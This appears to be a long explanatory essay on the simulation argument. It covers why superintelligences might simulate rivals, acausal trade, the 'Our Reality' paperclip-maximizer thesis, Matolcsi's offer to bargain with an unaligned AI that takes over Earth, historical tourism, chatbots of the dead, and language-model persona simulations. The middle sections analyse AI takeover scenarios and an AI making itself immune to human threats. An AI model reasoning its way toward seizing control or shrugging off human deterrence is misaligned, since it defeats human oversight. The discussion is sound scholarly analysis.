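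Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this approach on cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Each automaton was a row of cells, either on or off, and a fixed rule set each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules. They grouped the cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the blocks without tracking individual cells. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules and do not know whether the other 16 are impossible to simplify this way or just needed a longer search.

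Some of the new rules were no simpler than the old ones, while others were much simpler. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but a very simple rule predicts what happens to its larger solid blocks. Rule 110 can carry out any computation and is known to be irreducible. It also has a predictable coarse description, but that description is useless because it tracks only a five-cell pattern that never appears after the start. A system can therefore be predictable in some respects but not in the ones a researcher cares about.

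*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure obeys a simple law. Some historical questions may be like this. The effect of a plague on wages is an average over millions of people, so a superintelligence might calculate it without simulating any of them in detail. But whether a crisis ends in war may depend on what a few ministers decide in one week, and their decisions may not average out at any scale. Even then, the simulator might need detailed models of only those ministers and the people around them.

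The no-shortcut reply works only if the answers depend on details that every simpler model would miss, the records are good enough for the simulated period to resemble the real one, and someone wants the answers. Bostrom's suggestion is more convincing as a claim that mature minds would lose interest in the answers, because mathematical limits on computation don't affect what those minds find worth knowing.

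For the second possibility to be true, however, the loss of interest would have to be nearly universal and the scientific value extremely small, because the simulations may need very little computing time. At the 2003 paper's high estimate, a planet-sized computer could run a study of 9,900 complete histories in 0.15 seconds, and a historian with only a passing interest in the First World War might think that worthwhile. If consciousness depends on cell chemistry, the same study would take 172 days, and probably only someone with a serious interest in the question would run it.

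## Simulating rivals and other civilizations for strategic advantage

A civilization or AI system with no interest in history might still simulate people to learn what its rivals will be like. If it expects to meet other powerful agents, it needs to know what they want, and the best way to find out may be to study how such agents come into existence.

### Why a rival's origins would matter

An agent that spreads through space collecting resources, whatever its goals, may meet other agents doing the same. They could fight or make a deal, and the better choice for each depends on what the other values and whether it keeps agreements. The agent may not be able to observe a rival before they meet, because light from a distant civilization shows it as it was long ago, and a civilization that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first sign of it.

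But a rival superintelligence gets its values from the process that produced it, including the nature, politics and mistakes of the species that built it. The agent could therefore simulate many planets on which intelligent life might evolve, run each simulation until the inhabitants are about to build a superintelligence, and work out what kind they would build. The results would show how common each kind of rival is. The agent would simulate the inhabitants only because their decisions affect which superintelligence they build.

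An agent would not need human-like tastes to simulate rivals for strategic advantage. Even if mature minds would find little to learn from their own past, as Bostrom suggests, they could still want to avoid losing a war. However, most of the simulated civilizations would not be the simulator's own ancestors, so whether these count as ancestor simulations is a separate question.

### What the information is worth

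Suppose a simulator will meet one rival, equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. A trusting policy yields a payoff of 10 against a cooperative rival and 0 against a hostile one, while a guarded policy yields 4 against either. Without more information, the simulator should choose the trusting policy, which has an expected payoff of 5. If it knew the rival's type, it would trust a cooperative rival and guard against a hostile one, and its expected payoff would be 7, the average of 10 and 4. A simulation that reveals the type is therefore worth up to 2.

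The value changes with the odds.

| Chance that the rival is cooperative | Best expected payoff without the information | Expected payoff with it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

The information is most useful when the simulator's probability estimate is 40 percent, where the two policies are equally good, and very little use when the simulator is already nearly sure.

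Simulated histories would usually reveal less than this, because they show how common each type is without identifying a particular rival. Suppose the simulator thinks that either 80 percent or 20 percent of rivals are cooperative, and considers the two equally likely. If it learns that the figure is 80 percent, it will trust and expect 8, and if the figure is 20 percent, it will stay guarded and get 4. The average is 6, so this knowledge is worth 1 rather than 2. But the simulator can use the same result with every rival it meets. If it expects to meet a thousand, the study is worth 1,000 and requires no more resources.

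A civilization might not need to simulate many histories to learn how often rivals cooperate. If 80 percent of rivals are cooperative, a hundred runs would give an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, easily enough to show that trusting is the better policy. Finer decisions, such as how large an army to keep or what to offer each kind of trading partner, would take more runs.

The discussion so far assumes that the rival's type is fixed, but a rival that knows it may be simulated can also change its behavior. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do, for instance because the other is an AI system whose source code is available. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes such a game between Alice, who must decide whether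 to trust a robot, and Bob, who supplies it. In equilibrium, Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it blindly, and Bob sometimes supplies a robot that defects. Bob would never risk defecting if Alice always simulated, so she would have no reason to keep paying for simulation, but he could defect safely if she stopped altogether.

Suppose Alice has the payoffs from the example above, including the guarded policy. Simulating raises her payoff by 4 whenever the robot would have defected. She is therefore indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when 4 times the chance of defection equals the payoff she gives up to run a simulation. If she gives up 0.4, Bob defects 10 percent of the time, and if she gives up 0.04, he defects only 1 percent of the time. Simulation can therefore support a great deal of trust when it reduces her payoff only slightly. But Alice has the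 robot's specification. An agent preparing for rivals it has never encountered would have nothing like that, and could only simulate the worlds that might produce them.

### The argument that a paperclip maximizer runs our world

Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, apply this reasoning to us, arguing that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer. This is the standard name for an AI that values only one arbitrary thing, though they think that thing is almost certainly not paperclips. Such an AI would want to know which superintelligences it might encounter as it expands, so that it could decide how much of its resources to devote to military capacity. If superintelligences could infer each other's values before they met, they could also avoid some destructive conflicts and find opportunities to trade.

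The simulator would start with biological species because there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than of possible superintelligence. It would also avoid running a superintelligence inside the simulation, since that could be dangerous and other superintelligences might consider it hostile. Miller and Turchin's open letter to the supposed simulator, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, describes the simulator's purpose as cataloguing the births of systems like itself.

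A simulator with this aim would concentrate on the last years before a civilization builds a superintelligence. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to an AI or make sure they never build one. To save computing power, the simulator would probably fake most of earlier history and most of the distant universe, and many apparent people might not be conscious. It would also run more simulations of civilizations that arise early in the universe, because their AIs have more time to expand and are more likely to meet it. It would simulate wise species less often than reckless ones, because there are fewer kinds of superintelligence that share their creators' values than kinds that don't, so a smaller sample of wise species would be enough.

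One commenter adds that an efficient simulator would use importance sampling, which means running more simulations where the outcome is uncertain. In the commenter's example, someone testing a poker program plays each of 100,000 starting deals a hundred times, picks the 10,000 with the most variable results, and plays those another thousand times each. A standard rule in sampling theory is to divide runs in proportion to the standard deviation of the outcome. By that rule, a moment when history has an equal chance of going either way would get about five times as many runs as an equally common one where the odds are 99 to 1. The simulated people would then live disproportionately at turning points.

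Miller and Turchin cite many features of our situation as evidence:

- We live close to the creation of superintelligence and early in the history of the universe.
- We see no aliens, who might otherwise have interfered with what we build.
- History has no satisfying plot, which fits data collection better than entertainment.
- The world contains a great deal of suffering, to which a paperclip maximizer would be indifferent.

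Much of this evidence is weak. People in an unsimulated civilization at our stage would also live just before superintelligence and have a history without a plot. These observations favor the simulation only if worlds with more people like us deserve more weight, a contested principle discussed earlier. The paper also cites both the complexity of our world and the simplicity of its physical laws as evidence, but acknowledges that the second weakens the first.

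Their thesis rests on four premises: (1) humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer; (2) humans are fairly typical, so other civilizations will do the same; (3) such systems will devote significant resources to working out what other superintelligences are like; and (4) we are probably in whichever kind of simulation contains the most people like us. Only the third is about what a mature agent would choose to do, and it could be true even if the other three are false. One commenter points out that the third premise doesn't require a paperclip maximizer, because a superintelligence that shared its creators' values would also want to know whom it might meet.

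### Whether simulated histories would tell it enough

*Our Reality* lists several ways its thesis could be wrong. One is that superintelligences are so rare, and the universe is expanding so fast, that a paperclip maximizer could be almost certain never to meet another. That would greatly reduce the value of the information but might not eliminate it. If the chance of a meeting were one in a million, the study would be worth a millionth as much. But by the 2003 paper's high estimate, a planet-sized computer could simulate a hundred histories in milliseconds, and an agent with galaxies at stake might well run them anyway.

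All superintelligences might also be able to predict each other from game theory alone. Their values might be much the same too. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) raises the possibility that almost all failures to align an AI, across all civilizations, lead to AIs that are misaligned in the same direction. A superintelligence that knew this would have little reason to run simulations. If it only suspected this, it might run a few to check, and stop if the results all agreed.

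A commenter on *Our Reality* raises a more serious objection: the simulation has to stop before the new superintelligence uses too much computing power, but that superintelligence would go on developing long afterward. The commenter compares the project to studying human psychology by examining our single-celled ancestors, and would rather prepare for war by building weapons and studying advanced game theory. The best reply is that an agent's goals may last even when its abilities change greatly. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, since a version of it that wanted something else would make fewer. The simulator could then learn a rival's goals from its origins, though not its technology or tactics. But it would still have to predict those goals from a civilization that had not quite finished building the AI, and small details of the last step may determine what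 the AI values.

Other commenters doubt that the simulator would need a world as detailed as ours. Engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and a simulator could probably predict roughly what AI a species would build from much simpler models, perhaps with no conscious people in them. One commenter expects a simulation with a particular purpose to have physical laws tailored to it, whereas ours seem to require vast computation. Others reply, as Bostrom does, that a simulation can leave out most physical detail. This answers the objection about physics, but not the suggestion that the simulator could also leave out conscious people.

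One commenter doubts that humans could build anything that would surprise a simulator, and suggests that the simulators are trying to solve philosophy. Other civilizations might have ideas that the simulators missed, or reveal blind spots in the simulators' approach. If many civilizations independently settled on the same values or theory of rationality, that would be useful evidence too. Another commenter objects that the simulators would do better to share what they know than to create countless worlds full of bad philosophy. The first replies that the simulators' approach might be wrong but so attractive that anyone who learned it would stop looking for alternatives. On this account, the simulated people would have to be ignorant of this approach but able to think well enough to have ideas worth collecting.

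### Cooperation without contact

Agents might want models of each other even if they will never meet. Suppose two agents live too far apart to exchange any signal. Each can give up 1 unit of value to build something worth 3 units to the other, so each gains 2 if both build. Neither can pay the other or punish it for cheating, but suppose each can accurately model the other's decisions. Each could then build only if its model shows that the other follows the same policy. An agent that planned to cheat by not building would get nothing, because the other would predict this and not build either.

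This arrangement is called acausal trade, because neither side's action causes the other's. Bostrom describes it as one way very powerful agents could coordinate across the universe, each basing its choices on what it expects the others to choose. He adds that a powerful agent may also care about the behavior of much weaker ones. If one powerful agent models how humans act and adjusts its behavior accordingly, a second powerful agent affected by that change has a reason to care what humans do.

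To trade this way, an agent has to know who else exists, what they value and whether they would keep their side of the bargain. Simulated histories could help it learn all three. A commenter on *Our Reality* thinks that many parties would want models of people at our stage, because our choices may determine what happens to an enormous amount of resources. The commenter reasons that people who seem to have this much influence are much more likely to be simulated than to actually have it.

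An agent that considers only the effects its actions cause has no reason to build anything for a partner it can't affect. Agents willing to trade with such a partner may not need detailed simulations either, since they only have to predict its decision correctly. Two programs that can reason about each other's code might be able to do this with a short proof. Agents would simulate people mainly at an earlier stage, to find out which partners exist and what they want.

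### Simulations as an offer to an unfriendly AI

Simulations could also influence an agent that suspects it is inside one. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using them to deter a rogue AI. People would promise that if they built a friendly AI, they would later simulate the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, in circumstances it could not tell from the real ones. They would switch the copy off if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it pursue its goal if it spared humanity. A real rogue AI that knew about the promise would have to consider that it might be the copy.

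*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops the idea into a detailed offer. A future humanity that has developed AI safely simulates many societies on the verge of building AI, and watches what happens when an unfriendly AI takes over. The AI must leave the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must also modify itself so that it can never harm them, before it becomes intelligent enough to tell whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe; otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on.

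An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing Earth if its world is real, and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. If the probability of being in one is q, sparing Earth is the better choice when 10q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above 1/11 (about 9 percent). The loss may be larger than one planet, because leaving Earth habitable could delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, and thinks that enough people would contribute to give the AI a ten-millionth in return, which would keep the ratio of reward to loss at ten to one.

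Running many simulations can make up for poor odds of success. Suppose that only 1 percent of civilizations succeed with AI, that all the others lose control to an unfriendly AI, and that each successful civilization runs a thousand simulations. There would then be about ten simulated AIs for every real one, and each successful civilization would give up at most 10,000 planets. Matolcsi argues that a small number of people could provide these planets from their own share of the universe, so the rest of humanity would not have to agree.

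Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had already criticized proposals of this kind, disputes this one in the comments. He argues that uncertainty about whether humanity will succeed doesn't imply that it succeeds in a sizable fraction of possible worlds. Someone may assign a 50% chance to a distant digit of pi being odd, but the digit is the same in every world. Similarly, the facts of computer science and human politics may already have settled the outcome. If our survival requires 75 lucky coincidences, each with a 50% chance, only about one in 4 × 10^22 worlds like ours survives. The survivors could not obtain a single star for the others even by trading everything they own.

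Matolcsi replies that the survivors only have to be similar enough to us to have the same idea, so we can count worlds that diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares agrees that 75 chance events are plenty if they happened 50 years ago, when they could have changed who was born. But survivors in worlds that diverged that long ago would have far more failed worlds to rescue. Other bidders might also offer the AI more, and the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves.

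Soares also thinks that the number of simulations doesn't matter, only the total reward. To a consistent maximizer, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth no more than one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi agrees about such an AI, but thinks that the first AI to take over may reason more like humans do and give more weight to the chance that it is in a simulation. He also puts the chance at about 50 percent that the survivors would need simulations anyway, to find out what unfriendly AIs want and which of them spare people. If Soares is right and other ways of predicting an AI are good enough, a successful humanity could make the same bargain with very few simulations.

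Another commenter points out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations of its younger self, in which the copies lose nothing by ignoring humans. A young AI would then think it more likely to be in one of these than in a simulation run by humans. If AIs win in 99 worlds out of 100, they have 99 times the resources humans have for this. Matolcsi answers that running the simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not.

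It is also unclear whether future people would keep the promise. Critics compare the promise to a child's vow to spend all their adult earnings on comic books. Matolcsi thinks that an adult might well honor a vow to spend one part in a hundred million of those earnings. The AI doesn't need to be certain that humans will keep the promise. If it is sure that it is in a simulation run by humans but thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep their promise, sparing Earth still has an expected value of five planets.

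Nelson's plan relies partly on a threat, and an AI could defeat it if, before learning anything about the world, it made itself ignore all threats. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to refuse to give in to threats because giving in would invite more of them. Matolcsi's version is less vulnerable because it offers a reward, and an AI that refuses is still treated decently.

A similar scheme could give almost any civilization a reason to simulate weaker beings. One commenter on *Our Reality* imagines simulators who fear a more powerful adversary. These simulators run tests that reward agents for being kind to the weak, hoping the adversary will wonder whether it is in such a test. The commenter recognizes that this would not work on an adversary able to map everything that exists, unless the simulators could deceive it even about mathematics and logic.

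### Whether kind and unkind simulators cancel out

A common objection to such schemes is that for every simulator who would reward an AI for sparing people, one can imagine another who would reward it for killing them. For example, a future AI might simulate its own origins and favor copies that pursue their goals ruthlessly. If the two kinds of simulator are equally likely, the AI should ignore both. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. One can also imagine a god who rewards disbelief.

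Matolcsi replies that being able to imagine both kinds of simulator doesn't make them equally likely. He argues that an AI in our world should ask who would have a reason to simulate this particular situation. A successful humanity is an obvious candidate, and some humans have said publicly that they want to reward AIs that spare people. He wrote his proposal partly to give a future AI evidence of that intention. He grants that the AI might find so many other possible simulators that humanity no longer stands out, but he thinks this is unlikely.

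The difference needed depends on the stakes. Suppose an AI gives a 20 percent chance to simulators who would reward mercy with ten planets, 5 percent to simulators who would reward ruthlessness with ten, and 75 percent to its world being real. Sparing Earth then gains an expected 2 planets from the first group, gives up 0.5 from the second, and loses 0.75 from the chance that the world is real, for a net gain of 0.75. If both kinds of simulator have a 20 percent chance, their rewards cancel and the AI loses 0.6 planets on average by sparing Earth.

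The objection therefore gives an AI good reason to be cautious about acting on guesses about its simulators, but it does not show that simulations would be rare. Kind and unkind simulators give the AI opposite incentives, but both add to the number of simulated worlds. The people in those worlds might not be conscious, though. Matolcsi would prefer to use unconscious imitations or willing actors from outside the simulation, and would create conscious humans only if the AI could otherwise detect the deception.

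## Simulating people for entertainment, art and remembrance

Simulators might want to experience the past, or bring it back, for reasons other than learning from it. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) expects a future society to overcome the legal and ethical obstacles and create large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations. When he announced the paper on a mailing list for humanities scholars, he named four uses: "reflective nostalgia", historical research, testing new forms of AI, and backing up civilization in dangerous times. He thinks simulators would probably end each run around 2050, when the people inside could start running their own simulations.

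Testing AI is closer to research than to remembrance, and it might not take many simulations. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, estimate that confining an early general AI to a virtual world would take between ten and a few thousand. Jenkins's list leaves out entertainment, which others expect to be one of the most common motives.

### Visiting the past

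In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) reasons by analogy with the simulations people already enjoy. Storytelling led to plays, films and virtual reality, and people keep getting better at role-playing. Hanson expects our descendants to run some historical simulations out of intellectual curiosity, but to run perhaps the "vast majority" for entertainment.

In his example, someone in the future asks to play a famous movie actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. Full detail takes a lot of computation, so the program supplies it only where the player would notice. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the player went for a walk, the program could erase the people at the party and create new ones for the street. It could generate distant people from statistics or old recordings, and fill out a crowd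 with simple programs that mumble "peas and carrots", as movie extras supposedly once did.

In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) calculates how many such visits there could be. His visitors have implants that feed artificial experiences to their brains and can temporarily replace their memories with those of someone living in 2002. He supposes that humanity lasts another 10,000 generations with an average population of ten billion, and that each person spends one simulated day in 2002, for a total of 100 trillion simulated days. The six billion people alive in 2002 lived through only about 2 trillion days that year, so simulated days would outnumber real ones by about fifty to one.

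The ratio is so high because all the visitors go to the same year. By Bostrom's figures, humanity has lived about 1.8 quadrillion days in total. If the visitors spread out over all of history in proportion to population, their trips would add only about 5 percent to that. Dainton does think the early twenty-first century might attract more visitors than most periods. But each trip needs only the visitor's own mind, which still runs on a brain outside the simulation, so this tourism might not create any simulated people.

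### How much history a visitor needs

Even if everyone at the party were conscious, the party would contain very little experience compared with a complete history. The table compares several things a simulator might want, using illustrative cast sizes and again counting 100 billion lives of 50 years as one history.

| What the simulator wants | Conscious people | Runs with as much experience as one complete history |
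|---|---|---|
| A night at Hanson's party | 200 for 8 hours | 27 trillion |
| Ten generations of one person's ancestors | 2,046 for 50 years each | 49 million |
| A lost home town | 10,000 for 20 years | 25 million |
| The whole world in 2002 | 6 billion for one year | 830 |
| Everyone who lived before maturity | 100 billion for 50 years each | 1 |

If each of Dainton's 100 trillion future people held one such party, the guests' experiences would add up to less than four complete histories.

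A host might have enough computing power to simulate everyone, since by the 2003 paper's high estimate a planet-sized computer could run a complete history in microseconds. If visitors want to ask the other guests about their childhoods, the guests need memories that fit together, and the surest way to produce those might be to let the guests live through the events. But the host would have to run history only once, up to New Year's Eve 1999, and could then start every party from a saved copy, so billions of visits could share a single complete history.

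The second possibility could therefore be true even if people in every mature civilization loved visiting the past. A civilization with many historical games might run no ancestor simulations, or only one. Its games might still contain many conscious people, but those people would probably not be a fair sample of humanity.

### Why famous people would appear more often

In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom asks whether some people have more reason than others to believe that they are simulated. He imagines an extremely prominent person who is astonished to be in a position that hardly anyone else occupies. Simulators may well be more interested in such people than in the average person. If some simulations are partial, the simulators might model a few key individuals in enough detail to make them conscious. They might simulate everyone else only during encounters with those individuals, or fill them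 in with statistical patterns that have no experiences. Prominent people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience.

Suppose simulators run a million single-person simulations of each of a thousand celebrities, and none of anyone else. Each celebrity then has a million simulated versions and one original, so only people living as one of those celebrities have good reason to suspect they are simulated. Bostrom calls the reasoning behind such inferences "murky". Turchin and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how unusual they are, and also think most lives would be too boring for a game unless the player controls a character only occasionally.

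Hanson therefore advises people who might be in a simulation to live more for today, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy. Bostrom thinks the reasons for this advice may be sound but are quite weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them. Dainton doubts that anyone could follow all the advice at once, and suspects that trying might make a person obnoxious enough to hasten the end of the simulation.

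### Whether direct stimulation would replace entertainment

Mature beings might not bother with historical games. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests that they may regard recreation as a very inefficient way of getting pleasure, because they could get it with far fewer resources by stimulating the brain's reward centers directly. Beings who wanted only pleasure would then have no need to simulate people from the past.

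One reply is that people want more than pleasure. Dainton discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives users whatever experiences they like. Nozick thought few people would connect themselves permanently, and he was most disturbed that the machine would live their lives for them. If people cared only about how their lives felt, they would have no reason to refuse, but many also want to do things, know other people and have their efforts matter. For example, a person who wants to hear a great-grandmother explain why she emigrated cannot get that by having their reward center stimulated.

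Nozick's experience machine is itself a kind of simulation, but Dainton argues that the example doesn't count against virtual tourism, because the machine's users are passive and alone. He sees no reason why life in a simulation should be worth less than life outside it if people make their own decisions and meet other minds that do the same. If he is right, people who reject direct stimulation have a reason to want conscious company, which requires simulating more people than a solitary game does.

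This reply relies on how present-day people react to a thought experiment, and mature beings may not share their desires. Still, a few people with older tastes would be enough to keep historical games going. The dispute matters less for whether anyone would simulate complete histories, because most of those people would probably be content with simulated parties.

### Art, nostalgia and paying customers

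An artist might want to simulate a complete history because anything smaller would be a different work. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) includes a museum exhibit among the possible purposes of a simulated universe, alongside education, entertainment and research. An exhibit needs only one run, however many people visit it. But mature civilizations may last a long time, so even an eccentric art form could produce more complete histories than a hugely popular game. If one artist per century made a complete history, there would be 100,000 of them after ten million years. If one civilization in ten matures and only one mature civilization in a thousand has such a tradition, there would still be ten simulated histories for every original.

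Nostalgia would usually call for a narrower simulation. Someone who misses a childhood home wants a particular town in particular decades, probably with only a few of its residents simulated in any depth. A whole civilization could be nostalgic for its early days, but its members could all visit the same simulation.

Katsamakas describes three ways to organize such a project, which would lead to different numbers of runs. An organization could run a simulation for its own purposes and might need only one. It could sell simulations as a service, perhaps by subscription, and there could be billions if every client wanted a private world. Or it could operate a platform where outside developers add content and many users could share one world. The private worlds would not have to be complete histories, since a client who wanted a week in ancient Rome would have no reason to pay for earlier periods.

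Katsamakas argues that any simulation must have a business justification, because even an advanced civilization will use its resources as productively as possible while it seeks further growth. This is doubtful for individuals, who already spend time and money on hobbies that earn nothing. The argument is more plausible if conscious simulations require a lot of resources. Katsamakas also suggests that running a universe for fifteen billion years would be a poor use of time, which might be evidence that ours is not simulated. But a simulator could start the simulation at a recent date and include evidence of an older universe, or run it much faster than real time.

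### Restoring the dead

Remembrance could justify simulating everyone, because nearly everyone who has died was somebody's relative. *Are We Living in a Family History Simulation?* (2013) concludes that if people ran many simulations of their family histories, we would probably already be living in one. Thirty generations back, a family tree has about a billion places, more than the number of people alive at the time. The same people must fill many of those places, and the trees of different families merge. Descendants who each wanted to simulate their own family's past would need to simulate much of the same world, so they could share one simulation.

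Turchin and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which a superintelligent AI resurrects the dead by simulating the whole world from whatever data about them survives, filling the gaps with random noise. Each person would relive their original life and then wake up somewhere better. Lost information is a bigger problem for mourners, who want a particular person back, than for historians, who can learn from simulating any plausible medieval farmer.

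Dainton reports that the physicist Frank Tipler proposed a way around this. If minds are computations and the number of possible human lives of finite length is finite, a computer with effectively infinite power could simulate them all, including the lives of the dead, even if no record of them survived. Tipler estimated that storing every possible variant of our visible universe would take at most 10^(10^123) bits, a number with about 10^123 digits. Dainton objects that the scenario depends on "a good many colossal ifs", and Bostrom's planet-sized computers would be of no use for it.

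Turchin and colleagues think one simulation could be enough to resurrect the dead. If every mature civilization ran exactly one, simulated people could never outnumber unsimulated ones, and if one civilization in ten matured, about 9 percent of people would be simulated. But a benevolent AI might have a reason to run more. If other simulators might create copies of the dead and let them suffer, it could run so many good simulations that most copies of any person would be in a good one. It would then want to run as many as its resources allowed, though Turchin and colleagues question whether this plan is feasible or desirable.

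Backing up a civilization may not require simulation. A stored copy of a brain has no experiences until someone runs it, and the owners could keep the files for a million years without running them. They might run a few of the copies to check that they work, or all of them after a catastrophe. But survivors who wanted their civilization back would presumably continue it from the last backup instead of repeating its history.

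### Imitations of the dead today

People already pay for rough imitations of individuals. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build these imitations from emails, photos and voice recordings, and Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reports a growing market. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) mentions a family that created an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting a dead brother. However, in a survey cited in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’* (Beauchemin, 2026), most Canadians said they would not turn to such a chatbot after losing a partner.

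This is some evidence that the wish to bring people back is common enough to support a business, but customers ask for one person at a time and may not need an accurate copy. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than perfect accuracy in making a chatbot seem real. One user quoted in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* accepts that he is "just talking to a character" and not to his cousin.

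But inaccuracy can do harm. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) recounts a case from a Fudan University study of 26 users. A woman showed a photograph to a chatbot that imitated her dead grandmother, and the chatbot described a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the chatbot had invented it. The philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion".

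Ethicists have mostly responded by proposing safeguards. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warned that chatbots of the dead could cause psychological harm and even digitally "haunt" the bereaved, and called for design safety standards. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, would judge each use of an imitation, whether of a living, recently dead or historical person, by its likely harm and proportionality, with attention to transparency, authenticity, access, and consent to use the person's information. A mature civilization that required consent from the dead could restore people who had agreed in advance, but not a complete history, because almost everyone in it would have died before anyone could ask them.

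## Today's simulations of people with language models

Chatbots of the dead are a small part of the business of simulating people. Since 2023, researchers and companies have used large language models to play shoppers, voters, patients and the residents of a small town. None of these programs comes close to an ancestor simulation, but they show what people do when they first become able to simulate others, and how much detail they choose to include.

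### How a language-model agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. To make it play a person, a programmer writes a profile of the person, describes a situation, and asks the model what this person would say or do. The profile might describe a 58-year-old retired nurse who lives in Ohio and votes in every election. The simplest programs of this kind are synthetic respondents, which only answer questionnaires in character.

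A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next and can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that has to act over several days needs a memory. In *Generative Agents* (2023), the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave each agent a list of its observations, written in ordinary sentences. Before each decision, the program selects the most recent, important and relevant entries and gives them to the model. It also periodically has the model draw general conclusions from recent entries and adds them to the list, a process Park and colleagues call reflection. For example, an agent that has often seen a neighbor working late might conclude that the neighbor is devoted to his job. The model also plans the agent's day by writing an outline, dividing it into smaller tasks, and revising it when something unexpected happens.

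The model also gives its decisions as text. If it writes that the nurse walks to the café, ordinary code moves her there on a map. No part of this procedure reproduces how a brain works. One model can play every character in turn, and between turns each character is stored only as text.

This imitation takes little computation. A small model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations for each word or word fragment it reads or writes. If it reads 500 of these and writes 50, one survey answer takes about 8 trillion operations. By the estimates in Bostrom's 2003 paper, a brain that considers the question for ten seconds performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations, about a hundred to a hundred thousand times as many as the model. If a conscious simulation had to include cell chemistry, it would take more than ten trillion times as many as the model. A language model a hundred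 times larger would need nearly as much computation as the lowest brain estimate, but still far less than the others.

### From one town to billions of profiles

The town in *Generative Agents* had 25 residents, who formed relationships, passed on news and organized a party. Park and colleagues interviewed the agents, then had 100 people compare answers from four versions of each agent with answers a human had written for the same character. The evaluators found the version with memory, reflection and planning the most believable. But the characters were invented, so nobody could check whether they behaved as real people would have.

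*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) next modeled real individuals. The researchers interviewed more than 1,000 US adults, gave the transcripts to language models, and compared the models' survey answers with the participants' own. The participants took the surveys again two weeks later, because people do not always repeat their own answers. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the original result was that the models matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as the participants did when they retook it.

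That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a model given only a person's demographic details also scores high. In a November 2026 revision of the study, cited by Hou and Wang (2026) in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. With only demographic details, the agents got 60.4 percent of answers right, or 76 percent of the human rate. With both interviews and earlier survey answers, they got 72.8 percent right, or 92 percent of the human rate.

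Other researchers have tried to simulate large numbers of people. *Conditional Endorsement* mentions a simulated society of more than 10,000 agents for studying a universal basic income. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, describe platforms that simulate millions of social-media users. The largest figure comes from MatrAIx, a project that Harvard and MIT started. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), more than 200 researchers took part and built 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive.

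A persona, however, is only a description until a model plays it. If a model answered a ten-minute questionnaire as each of the 8.3 billion personas, it would simulate about 158,000 years of human activity. Matching the 5 trillion years of life in one complete history would take about 32 million such surveys, even if every answer involved as much experience as a human's.

Simulations of small worlds produce stranger results when they run for longer. 虎嗅网 reports that agents in the Emergence World experiment fell in love, married and even suspected that they were living in a simulation. Language models learn from text in which people voice that suspicion, so this is poor evidence that any agent was really wondering whether it was simulated.

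### Who pays for simulated people

Park went on to found Simile, which simulates customers for marketing and product research. Clients question AI "twins" of real consumers instead of conducting ordinary market research, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). In July 2026, Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. It had raised $100 million five months earlier and wants to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth, according to the Chinese financial news item *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (中财网, 2026).

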